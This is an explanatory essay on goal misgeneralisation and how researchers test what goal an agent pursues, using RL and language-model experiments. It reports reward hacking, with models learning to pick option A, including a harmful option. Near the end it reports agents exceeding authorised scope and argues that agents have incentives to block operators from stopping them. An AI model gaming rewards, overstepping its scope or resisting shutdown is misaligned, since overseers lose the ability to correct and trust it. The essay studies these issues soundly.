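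"Follow the partner" doesn't quite describe the proxy either, because in one episode the bot took a wrong route for the first half and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating the wrong route alone. "Do what the partner did" fits better, but it doesn't specify whether the agent remembers a path across the ground or an order of spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues raise this question and suggest moving the spheres when the bot disappears while keeping their order the same. This is the moved-cheese test applied in the middle of an episode.

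### Why the agent never learned to check

The project measured how much the agent gained from its partner with a score called cultural transmission,

$$\text{CT} = \frac{F + H - 2S}{2E},$$

where E is the expert's points and the other letters are the agent's points with the expert present throughout (F), present for the first half only (H) and absent throughout (S). For an agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing, F is E, H is E/2 and S is 0, which gives a score of 0.75. One that also remembers the route scores close to 1. One that does equally well alone scores 0.

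In a small, flat field with four spheres, the agent's score rose to 0.75 as it learned to follow, then towards 1 as it learned to remember, then fell back towards 0 while its points kept increasing. By then it had learned to try spheres, work out the order from its rewards and beat the bot. This behaviour would have protected it from an anti-expert. It seems the agent had to learn to follow before it could learn this. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the journal version of the work, that an agent trained without a partner just learned to avoid the spheres and scored 0.

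The team was studying how agents learn from others, so it did not want the agent to become independent. It made the training tasks harder whenever the cultural transmission score passed an upper threshold, for example by enlarging the field, and easier when the score fell too low, so that following kept earning more reward than experimenting. Although the team set up the training to encourage following, the reward was always for visiting spheres in the correct order, and no designer would want the agent to collect penalties just to copy someone.

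Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute the failure to training partners that were almost always right. They propose training the agent with a mix of partners, including some that are clumsy and some that have different goals, so that it learns whom to copy and when to explore alone. Games with these partners would serve as distinguishing levels, like the CoinRun levels with a misplaced coin.

### Shields that are no longer needed

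Monster Gridworld, another experiment by Shah's team, differs from the sphere game in that the tester only makes the episode longer, rather than changing who else is present. The agent moves around a grid that it can see in full. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. If a monster catches the agent while it has a shield, it loses no points, and the monster and the shield disappear.

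Shields are useful only while there are monsters. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always still around, and another on episodes of 100 steps, then ran both for 200 steps. Both collected shields early on. Once the monsters had gone, the agent trained on longer episodes switched almost entirely to apples, while the one trained on short episodes kept collecting many extra shields. It also collected some apples, so its goal was a mixture rather than shields alone.

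Starting the short-episode agent from every square of the grid would not have exposed this if each test also lasted 25 steps. Monsters would have been present nearly throughout, so collecting shields would have been sensible from any square. A longer episode reveals the proxy because the agent's own success eventually leaves it without monsters, a situation it rarely met in training. A tester could probably have seen the same behaviour within 25 steps by starting an episode without monsters, but would have needed to know which variable to change. Running an episode eight times as long requires no theory of what the agent has learned.

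Like the spare keys in Keys and Chests, the shields continued to attract the agent after they had stopped being useful. A milder explanation than a wrong goal is that the agent may be mistaken about the world. An agent that has rarely been in a grid without monsters has had little chance to learn that they don't come back, so it could be collecting shields to protect itself from a danger that no longer exists. One test would be to give the agent some experience of monster-free grids without any apples or shields to collect, and then see whether it still hoards.

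Monster Gridworld is also less natural than the sphere case. One of the researchers recalls, in the discussion of their post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, that they had this effect in mind from the start and had to adjust the game quite a bit to get a clean result. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so they made the monsters faster than the agent. The experiment shows that short training episodes can produce such a proxy, but gives little evidence of how often they do.

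The team also wanted a version in which the agent never stops learning and the world never resets, but could not find a training method that worked. They removed the shields and monsters and had the agent chop trees instead. It learned to chop as fast as it could and wiped out the trees, although chopping more slowly would have earned more reward in the long run. The trees eventually grew back. The post argues that continual learning does not remove the problem, because each new action tests what the agent has learned so far, and some mistakes could be permanent.

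### A definition that requires capability

Shah's team defines goal misgeneralisation by three conditions that hold in the test situation:

1. The system has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A system is "consistent" with a goal if it does well at that goal without further training, whether or not it represents the goal internally. It is "capable" of a task if it would need only a little tuning to become good at it, compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch.

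Langosco and colleagues' definition is for reinforcement learning and requires only that a policy acts in a goal-directed way and earns little of the intended reward. Shah's team's definition covers any learning system. One of their examples is Gopher, a DeepMind language model. They showed it ten sample conversations about sums such as x + y − 3, each with two unknown values that it had to ask for before answering. When given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?". A robot policy trained on demonstrations could also qualify, even if it had never received a reward.

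The two definitions also differ because of the first condition. Suppose a mouse that always runs to the corner is in a maze where the cheese is behind a door it has never learned to open. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, the mouse has misgeneralised its goal, but under the stricter one this is a capability failure, since the mouse could not have reached the cheese whatever it was pursuing.

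The stricter definition makes the sphere experiment harder to classify. Beside an anti-expert, the agent has to discover the order of the spheres by itself as well as walk to them, and Bhoopchand and colleagues found that their agent could not solve the task when no bot was present. One could argue that it follows the anti-expert because it has no better option, although standing still would be better. Tuning the agent briefly beside anti-experts and comparing it with a new agent trained the same way would show whether it meets the first condition.

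In two of their other episodes, the bot took the correct route for the first 900 steps. In one, the bot then disappeared and the agent continued correctly on its own, so by then it could do the task unaided. In the other, the bot switched to a wrong route, and the agent abandoned the correct one and followed the bot. Each result comes from a single recorded episode, but together they come closer to meeting all three conditions than the anti-expert test does.

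## A language-model agent in transformed grid worlds

The agent in the sphere game had to learn its task from its rewards. With a language-model agent, an experimenter can state the goal in the prompt and check whether the agent pursues it from different start states. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model receives a text grid with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position. It reasons, chooses one step up, down, left or right, and receives the updated grid. Its instructions are to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

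The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floor to a maze without loops. The researchers generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations and ran the model ten times on each grid, for 3,000 runs. A run failed if it took more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. If the shortest route was 20 steps, the limit was 30, so the model could walk at most five squares into a dead end and back without failing. Some failed runs might therefore have reached the goal with more steps.

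The main measure was the share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest route from its current position. This share fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 67% in full mazes. Open floor also makes a high score easier, because two of the four moves often lie on a shortest route.

### Turning the grid and swapping its ends

Arghal and colleagues then mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes leave the grid's difficulty the same because they don't alter its size, its wall density or the length of the shortest route. The corner-seeking mouse would fail the last test, because it would start in the corner it seeks and stay there.

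For each change, Arghal and colleagues compared the 300 original grids with their transformed versions using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses. No difference was statistically significant. Swapping start and goal came closest, with a p-value of 0.18 for its effect on the share of optimal moves. If the swap made no difference, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided 18% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model responds to the task itself rather than to incidental features of a layout.

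How strongly a null result supports this depends on how small an effect the test could detect. Suppose the differences between paired grids have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average over 300 pairs would then have a standard error of about 1.2 points. The test would almost certainly have detected a consistent effect of five points, but it could easily have missed an effect of one point.

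The test could also miss a large bias if its effects cancel out. For example, a model might make 95% of its moves correctly when the goal is to its right and 75% when the goal is to its left. If the original grids place the goal on each side equally often, mirroring them lowers the score by 20 points in half of the grids and raises it by 20 in the other half, so the average change is zero. A better check would be to sort the runs by the direction of the goal, or to compare the absolute differences with those between two batches of runs on the same grid.

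### A key with no door

The model did respond to one irrelevant feature. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the rest went towards the key.

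They also built grids with two equally short paths to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If it had no preference between the paths, we would expect at most about 50%. But it might favour that side even without the key, so a better baseline is how often it takes the same path when the key is absent. Recordings from the matching grids without the key could provide this figure. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a gap that chance could easily produce in about 100 runs.

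Preferring the path with the key is consistent with the stated goal when both paths are equally short, but taking a detour for the key is not, because the prompt asks for the fewest steps. In both cases the model usually ends on the goal square, so checking only whether it got there would miss its attraction to the key. The same check might also miss an attraction to the spare keys in Keys and Chests.

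Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler explanation is the wording of their prompt. Even for grids with no door, the prompt describes how keys and doors work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Running the same grids with a prompt that calls the object a pebble would help distinguish between these explanations.

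### Reading the model's map

A model may take a wrong turn because it is pursuing a different goal or because it is mistaken about where things are. To investigate, the researchers trained probes on the model's activations, as Bush and colleagues had done in Sokoban. A probe took the activations and the coordinates of a square and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

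A small neural network used as a probe identified up to 76% of squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The recovered maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but showed the walls poorly. Their accuracy fell from 75% to 60% once the model had finished reasoning.

On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many errors come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the recovered map did, at about 87% compared with 83%. Some wrong moves will fit an imprecise map by chance. Scoring the same moves against maps with the goal moved at random would show how many do.

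Other probes were used to predict the model's next ten moves at once. The best of them predicted the first move correctly 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% afterward. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly more often before the reasoning, 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but routes often continue in a straight line, so always guessing the same direction would be a fairer baseline.

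These probes show what information is present, but not that the model uses it. When the researchers replaced activations in a single layer with those from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved, the model's choice never changed in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer always changed it, but that is close to showing the model a different grid. The evidence is weaker than in Sokoban, where Bush and colleagues used their probes to redirect the agent.

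Arghal and colleagues showed the model the whole grid because it did badly when it could see only three squares away. It walked into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, which OpenAI released in November 2025, made the same mistakes except for walking into walls. The researchers give no scores for these trials. These observations describe models from late 2025, and later models may not have the same limits.

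### Dividing out capability

The share of optimal moves mixes how hard the model tries with how good it is at mazes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that separates them. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. For a policy π with capabilities c, it is

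$$\text{GD} = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} E[R_{\pi'}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

where R is the score on the task and Π_c is the set of policies with the same capabilities. A model that does as well as its abilities allow gets 1, even if its result is poor. A model that does no better than random choice gets 0.

The difficulty is estimating the best score a model could have reached. Everitt and colleagues break each task into parts, test the model on each part separately, and simulate the score it would get if it did each part as well within the whole task as it did separately. Their tasks use a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%, so it needs to average several.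 The part tested separately is estimating the height of one block.

Suppose the blocks are 7, 8 and 9 cm high. The best tower is 17 cm, and picking two blocks at random gives 16 cm on average. A model that measures each block once and stacks the two that seem tallest will find the best pair about 81% of the time, for an average of 16.78 cm. If the same model takes nine readings per block when its only task is to estimate heights, its errors are a third as large, and it could have built the 17 cm tower almost every time. Its goal-directedness is

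$$\frac{16.78 - 16}{17 - 16} = 0.78.$$

A second model might average its readings so badly that, even at its best, its estimates are no better than a single reading. It would also build towers of 16.78 cm, but it would score 1 because it can't do any better. The towers alone would not distinguish the two models.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite failed actions and irrelevant text, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Most models scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models often took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Motivational prompts helped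 only somewhat. All eight models are now old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

The measure also requires the tester to specify the goal. A mouse that can navigate any maze but always runs to the corner would score near 0 for reaching the cheese and near 1 for reaching the corner. A low score means that the agent isn't using its abilities for the specified goal, and a tester who suspects it is pursuing a proxy goal has to calculate the score for that goal too. It is disputed whether any such score measures something objective.

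### Pushing a computer agent off course

Swapping the start and goal changes where a run begins, whereas Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, disturbed agents partway through a run. Their agents used a mouse and keyboard on a simulated computer for tasks such as aligning text in a presentation.

The researchers recorded successful runs, replayed each run's actions three times, and kept only those that succeeded every time. They then returned to a point in the middle of a run and had a copy of the agent deliberately take a wrong step or two. The original agent carried on from there without being told about the error. To check whether it had returned to the earlier state, they replayed the rest of the original actions. They counted the agent as recovered if this completed the task and the restored screen closely matched the original.

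The table shows how often agents recovered without a prompt to do so, depending on how many steps they had.

| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

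Bang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely try to undo their mistakes, but their test measures whether an agent returns to an earlier state, not whether it reaches the goal. An agent that corrects a mistake and continues with the task will be further from the earlier state after ten steps than after two, and the test counts this as a failure even if the agent finishes the task. That may be why the first three agents score lower when they have more steps. In Flint's terms, an optimising system only has to end in the target set and doesn't have to return to its old path.

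When the researchers showed the agents the earlier state and told them to restore it, the recovery rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average. In complete runs, adding a recovery step whenever a detector flagged an error did little to improve task success. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, but each figure comes from only two runs of the benchmark, so neither change is clear. A more direct test of convergence would leave each agent in the disturbed state with its normal number of steps, check only whether it completes the task, and compare its success rate with that in undisturbed runs.

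### Blocking a route to the goal

An agent may also have to reach its goal by a different route. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two reinforcement learning methods. The ordinary method has the model attempt each task eight times and reinforces the attempts that do better than the others. The second method, TJPO, adds a bonus for attempts that go to different places.

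To calculate the bonus, TJPO lists the share of each attempt's trips that went to each location. An attempt that visits the countertop, the dresser and the cabinet once each has a third of its trips at each. One that visits only the toilet and the cabinet, once each, has half at each. The distance between these two lists is 0.71. Each attempt's bonus depends on its average distance from the other seven. If seven attempts take the first route and one takes the second, the average is 0.10 for each of the seven and 0.71 for the other, so training favours the rarer route. A single bonus shared by the whole group would cancel out, because the method compares attempts only with each other.

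In the example task, the agent had to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. After ordinary training, it took the same route in seven of eight attempts. After TJPO, its attempts split among three routes, and all of them succeeded.

For the main test, Fu and colleagues chose 15 tasks with two solutions, each using an object from a different kind of location. They blocked each location in turn, either by making it unavailable or by telling the agent to avoid it.

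| Condition | Ordinary training | TJPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Location unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| Agent told to avoid location | 77.1% | 85.4% |

This test is the household equivalent of putting a barrier in front of the mouse. Each location was blocked in turn, so about half of the tests probably blocked one the agent would not have used anyway, and the scores overstate how adaptable the agents are. If the ordinary agent has one usual location in each task and does as well as normal when the other is blocked, its 77.9% score would mean that it succeeded only about 57% of the time when its usual location was blocked.

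Varied practice apparently helped, as it did for the agents that Hamid and colleagues restarted in other rooms. The evidence covers only 15 tasks and one training run per method, so another run might give a different gap between the methods. As in Four Rooms, the success rates do not show why some attempts failed.

### When the right answer is always A

A language model can also learn a proxy from rewards, much as the mouse learned to go to the corner. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training set, the right answer was always option A. Only right answers were rewarded, but a model could get them either by solving the problem or by choosing A. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems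 with the answers in random positions.

Many of the models had learned to choose an answer by its position. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the problems right, about the same as always choosing A. After training with shuffled answers, it got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, although they had received the same rewards. Ability alone does not explain the difference. Models that could already solve most of the problems had less to gain from the shortcut, but Llama 3.1-8B was one of them.

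The training procedure may have made the shortcut easier to learn. In the first stage, the models answered with only a letter and no written reasoning. Solving the problems that way would be hard for a small model, but choosing A doesn't require solving them. Training a second set of models with reasoning from the beginning would show how much this mattered.

The models' written reasoning helps to distinguish a wrong goal from lost ability. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, but chose option A when the answer, 2, was option D. A language model used as a judge found that in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses, the reasoning supported the right answer but the chosen option was wrong. A model that always chose A would be wrong about 75% of the time, so by this measure Qwen2.5-3B had usually solved the problems it answered wrongly. A stricter check,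 which compared the final number in the reasoning with the right answer, found this mismatch in only 19% of responses. The true figure is uncertain, but even 19% means that many wrong choices did not come from an inability to do the maths.

Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 responses when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Swapping the options serves the same purpose as moving the cheese, and it shows that the model was choosing by position rather than from a preference for killing.

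The researchers then trained the models for another 200 steps with the answers shuffled. Some returned to solving the maths problems normally, but the habit of choosing A could persist on other questions. On 50 exam questions from other subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time in two of its three training runs. When killing was option A, it still chose it in 70% of responses.

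## What the end state reveals about an agent's goal, and what follows for alignment

Mishra and colleagues had to swap the order of two answers to learn whether a language model chose one because it involved killing or only because it was option A. Most end states also fit several explanations of why the agent reached them, and a high success rate from many starting conditions rules out only some of these.

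### From a repeated end state to a goal

To get from "the agent reaches this state from many starts" to "the agent has this state as its goal", a tester has to establish four things:

1. The agent ends in the state from nearly every start in a stated set. A success rate shows this.
2. The agent's choices are responsible. A robot whose body settles into one pose may finish there whatever it does, so the tester needs a baseline policy that ignores the goal.
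3. The agent adjusts its choices to get there. The tester can check by pushing it off course partway, the kind of disturbance that an optimising system in Flint's sense survives.
4. The tester has described the state correctly. The agent could be after anything that always accompanies the state, so the tester has to separate the two.

The mouse trained with cheese in the top-right corner could satisfy the first three conditions, but a tester who concluded that it wanted cheese would be wrong because it would not satisfy the fourth.

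Even an agent that meets all four may not represent the goal anywhere in its network. Koch and colleagues avoided this difficulty by judging a goal only on how well it predicts behaviour. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of explaining a system the intentional stance. Newton's laws predict more about a falling stone than "it wants to reach the ground", which leaves the shape of the stone's path unexplained. But saying that a Go program "wants to win" is far shorter than listing the numbers in its network.

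### The agents-and-devices test

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a run. An "agent" has a goal and mostly takes the best move towards it. A "device" follows a fixed rule that gives its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that a run τ came from an agent is

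$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

p_agt is the probability of the run averaged over a list of possible goals, and p_dev is its probability averaged over possible rules. Both averages also allow for different error rates. The grid has about 10¹⁴ error-free rules, so some rule fits almost any short run, but the average gives each rule very little weight.

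Suppose a mouse makes 12 moves in a maze with 300 possible goal squares, and every move is the single best move towards the same goal square. If we ignore goals that fit only part of the route, the probability of this run under the agent explanation is 1/300 × 1/13, or 1 in 3,900. The factor of 1/13 comes from averaging over error rates.

If the route is a straight corridor, the rule "keep going" explains it well. Averaged over rules, the probability of the route, p_dev, is 6/(13 × 14 × 15), or 1 in 455, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is only 10%. If the route winds, and with open floor ahead the mouse goes up three times and right three times after a move up, and does the same after a move right, no fixed rule of this kind predicts its turns. p_dev then falls to about 1 in 2.8 million, and the probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 99.9%.

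Orseau and colleagues' method gave sensible results on runs that they steered by hand. It classified triangles that ran in circles or turned whenever they met a wall as devices. It classified a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away as an agent, because so few routes lead there. Another triangle, which set off for one balloon and then switched to a different one, counted as an agent only when the researchers allowed agents to change goals.

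### Four kinds of run

Langosco and colleagues used the test to separate goal misgeneralisation from capability failure. They scripted four kinds of run in a 20 by 20 grid, so the runs imitate trained policies rather than coming from them:

- A familiar run takes the shortest path from a random start to the fixed goal of training.
- A misgeneralising run takes the same kind of path to the old goal after the goal has moved.
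- A capability failure starts in a random place and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross the one route that it has memorised.
- A robust run takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is.

The table gives their results. The middle columns are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Kind of run | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability of an agent |
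|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralising | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Dividing the formula above by p_agt gives the last column from the other two. If L stands for an entry in a middle column,

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,L_{\text{agt}} - L_{\text{dev}}}}.$$

For the misgeneralising run, the exponent is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9, which gives about one chance in eight million that the run came from a device. For the capability failure, the exponent is 3, which gives a probability of 0.047 that the run came from an agent. The published 0.0674 corresponds to a gap of 2.6, so the researchers probably rounded 72 and 69.

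By design, the misgeneralising run passes the test as easily as the robust one. A run passes if any goal on the list explains it, and the list includes the old goal square. The researchers' definition of goal misgeneralisation therefore also requires a low reward.

The verdict on the capability failure is weaker than it looks, because neither explanation does better than chance. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. A policy that failed more systematically could get a different verdict. The test would probably also class a policy as an agent if it replayed a memorised shortest path in a familiar maze. The memorisation would show only if the policy started somewhere new or was pushed off its route.

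Scoring runs together can show whether the mouse's goal was the cheese or the square the cheese was on, which scoring each run separately cannot. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese in ten mazes, with the cheese in a different place each time. The explanation that it goes to the cheese requires one choice from a list of about 300 goals. The explanation that it heads for a new fixed square each time requires ten such choices, which makes that explanation about 10²² times less probable.

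The method is hard to scale up. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tried it only in small grid worlds. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable and that a useful list of goals is generally hard to write down.

### Why behaviour underdetermines goals

Two goals can fit the same behaviour however much of it a tester records. Friedl and colleagues define this precisely for training. Let U be the intended goal, Ũ another goal, and S the set of conditions that training covers. The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if, for every condition σ in S,

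$$\arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde U].$$

Exactly the same policies are optimal for both goals throughout training. The paper then proves that if a training method may produce any policy that is optimal in training, and the two goals require very different behaviour outside training, the method may produce an agent that pursues Ũ there. Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem, the proof does not show how likely this is.

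Misgeneralisation also doesn't require exact ambiguity between goals during training. Mice trained with the cheese anywhere in a small corner region still used the corner as a proxy, even though going to the corner and stopping was no longer optimal.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, has a similar problem because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Amin and Singh that separates two causes. First, some rewards express the same preferences in different ways. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best, so no experiment can detect the difference, and there is no need to detect it. Second, some rewards agree only in the situations observed so far, and observing behaviour in a new situation could distinguish them.

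MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, show how easily a goal can fit. They score a policy by how much better "it is pursuing this goal" predicts its choices than random guessing does. Suppose the cheese is on the left or the right and a mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes it wants cheese also gives that move a probability of 80%, so its score is

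$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. But any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of making exactly the moves it makes, so the score is informative only if the tester considers goals about states of the world and excludes goals about the agent's own actions.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a means to an agent's goal can look like the goal itself. If the agent's actions can affect the final outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for controlling that state as for controlling the outcome. A mouse that can reach cheese only by opening a door will therefore seem to want the door open at least as much as the cheese.

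### Changes that separate the candidates

Each pair of explanations in the table fits the same ordinary runs but predicts different behaviour after the change.

| One explanation | Another explanation | Change that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a learned movement | Steers to a place | Push the agent off course |
| Steers to a place | Seeks the object there | Move the object |
| Seeks a colour | Seeks a shape | Offer two objects with one feature each |
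| Wants an object for itself | Wants it as a means | Make the object useless and time short |
| Has the wrong goal | Is mistaken about the world | Let the agent learn the missing fact, without rewards, and test again |
| Copies its partner | Seeks the reward | Make the partner unreliable |

If a tester has 1,000 candidate goals and each test rules out half of those left, ten tests are enough to identify one. But the tests don't rule out goals that nobody has thought of. For example, a tester who hasn't thought of using a larger grid won't distinguish "the top-right corner" from "column 5, row 5".

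### Whether goal-directedness is an objective property

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main argument is that a goal can be described at different levels of detail. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse may want cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tester can always add another condition to a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to choose between the two versions.

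They add that the usual models assume the agent acts alone. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. They also don't expect to find goals by looking inside a network, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers on one of two tasks and could not tell from the weights which task a classifier had learned.

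They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that, for nearly all systems, whether they meaningfully have a goal depends on a reference point the observer chooses arbitrarily.

The best reply is that the measurement is relative but not arbitrary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate goals. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, yet two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, once a tester has named "the cheese" and "the corner" as candidate goals, anyone can move the cheese and see which one predicts where the mouse goes.

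The observer's choices also matter less as the evidence grows. In the straight corridor, cutting the list of goals from 300 to 30 would raise the probability of an agent from 10% to 54%, enough to reverse the conclusion. On the winding route, lengthening the list to 30,000 would lower the probability only from 99.9% to 88%.

Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment with classifiers does little to weaken this reply, since it looked for goals in the raw weights of very simple networks. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, read planned routes from a Sokoban agent's activations and used them to redirect the agent. The argument about fine description is stronger, and no test will yield the one true description of what an agent wants. But a designer doesn't need that description to know whether an agent will run past the coin. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if researchers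 state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

The reply still leaves a practical weakness. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they end up spending their time in different parts of the world. A goal that predicts behaviour well from one set of starts may predict it badly from another. They suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, would keep predicting behaviour after such changes, but leave this to future work.

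### A wrong goal pursued well

A competent agent with the wrong goal is more dangerous on average than an incompetent one only if wrong goals are more likely to be disastrous than end states reached at random. Suppose one end state in 1,000 is disastrous. An incompetent agent that ends up in a random state causes a disaster 0.1% of the time. A competent agent always causes one if its goal is the disastrous state and never does otherwise. If wrong goals were spread evenly over the 1,000 states, the average risk would be 0.1% for both agents.

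The missing premise is that wrong goals tend to lead to harm. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier arguments that gaining power, deceiving operators and avoiding being switched off are useful for many different goals. If so, a capable agent could be dangerous even when its goal sounds harmless. The mice and CoinRun agents provide no evidence for this premise, because they have no way to gain power in their environments.

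Incompetence can also be more worrying than competent pursuit of the wrong goal. A robot that drops things at random can be very dangerous in some workplaces, while an agent with a proxy close to the intended goal can still be useful, like the mouse that usually found the cheese despite its attraction to the corner. A competent agent with a wrong goal also behaves consistently, so one well-chosen test may expose it.

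Whether an agent's accidents or its goal matters more probably depends on what the agent can do. For a weak agent in a dangerous place, accidents are the larger risk. As an agent becomes able to affect more of the world, it has fewer accidents and its goal matters more. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during evaluations and affected outside organisations. However, a record of an agent's actions does not by itself establish its goal.

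### A right goal and an operator who wants to stop it

A tester who pushes a mouse off course hopes it will head for the cheese again. But lifting the mouse out of the maze is also a disturbance, so a mouse that overcame every disturbance would try to get back in after an operator removed it.

The incentive can be strong even when the goal is the intended one. Suppose the mouse could block the operator by taking five extra steps. The maze training's penalty of 0.1% per step would reduce its reward by about 0.5%, so blocking would increase its expected reward whenever the chance of being stopped was greater than that. The calculation is the same whether the mouse wants the cheese or the corner. *The Veto Variable* argues more generally that human override is a disadvantage for an agent with any goal that meets certain conditions about persistence.

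But an agent that still reaches its goal after being moved may do nothing to avoid being stopped, even if it has an incentive to. Training reinforces only what an agent has tried, and no mouse in these experiments met an operator that it could block.

One could also say that a goal isn't quite right if it gives an agent reason to resist its operators. If the designer wants "reach the cheese, unless someone says stop", an agent that stops when told to has succeeded. An agent that is unsure what people want may have reason to let them stop it. In the off-switch game, a simple model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, such a robot can do better by letting a person decide whether to switch it off, because it can learn about the person's preferences from that decision. This incentive weakens as the robot becomes more certain of those preferences, or if the person often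 makes mistakes.

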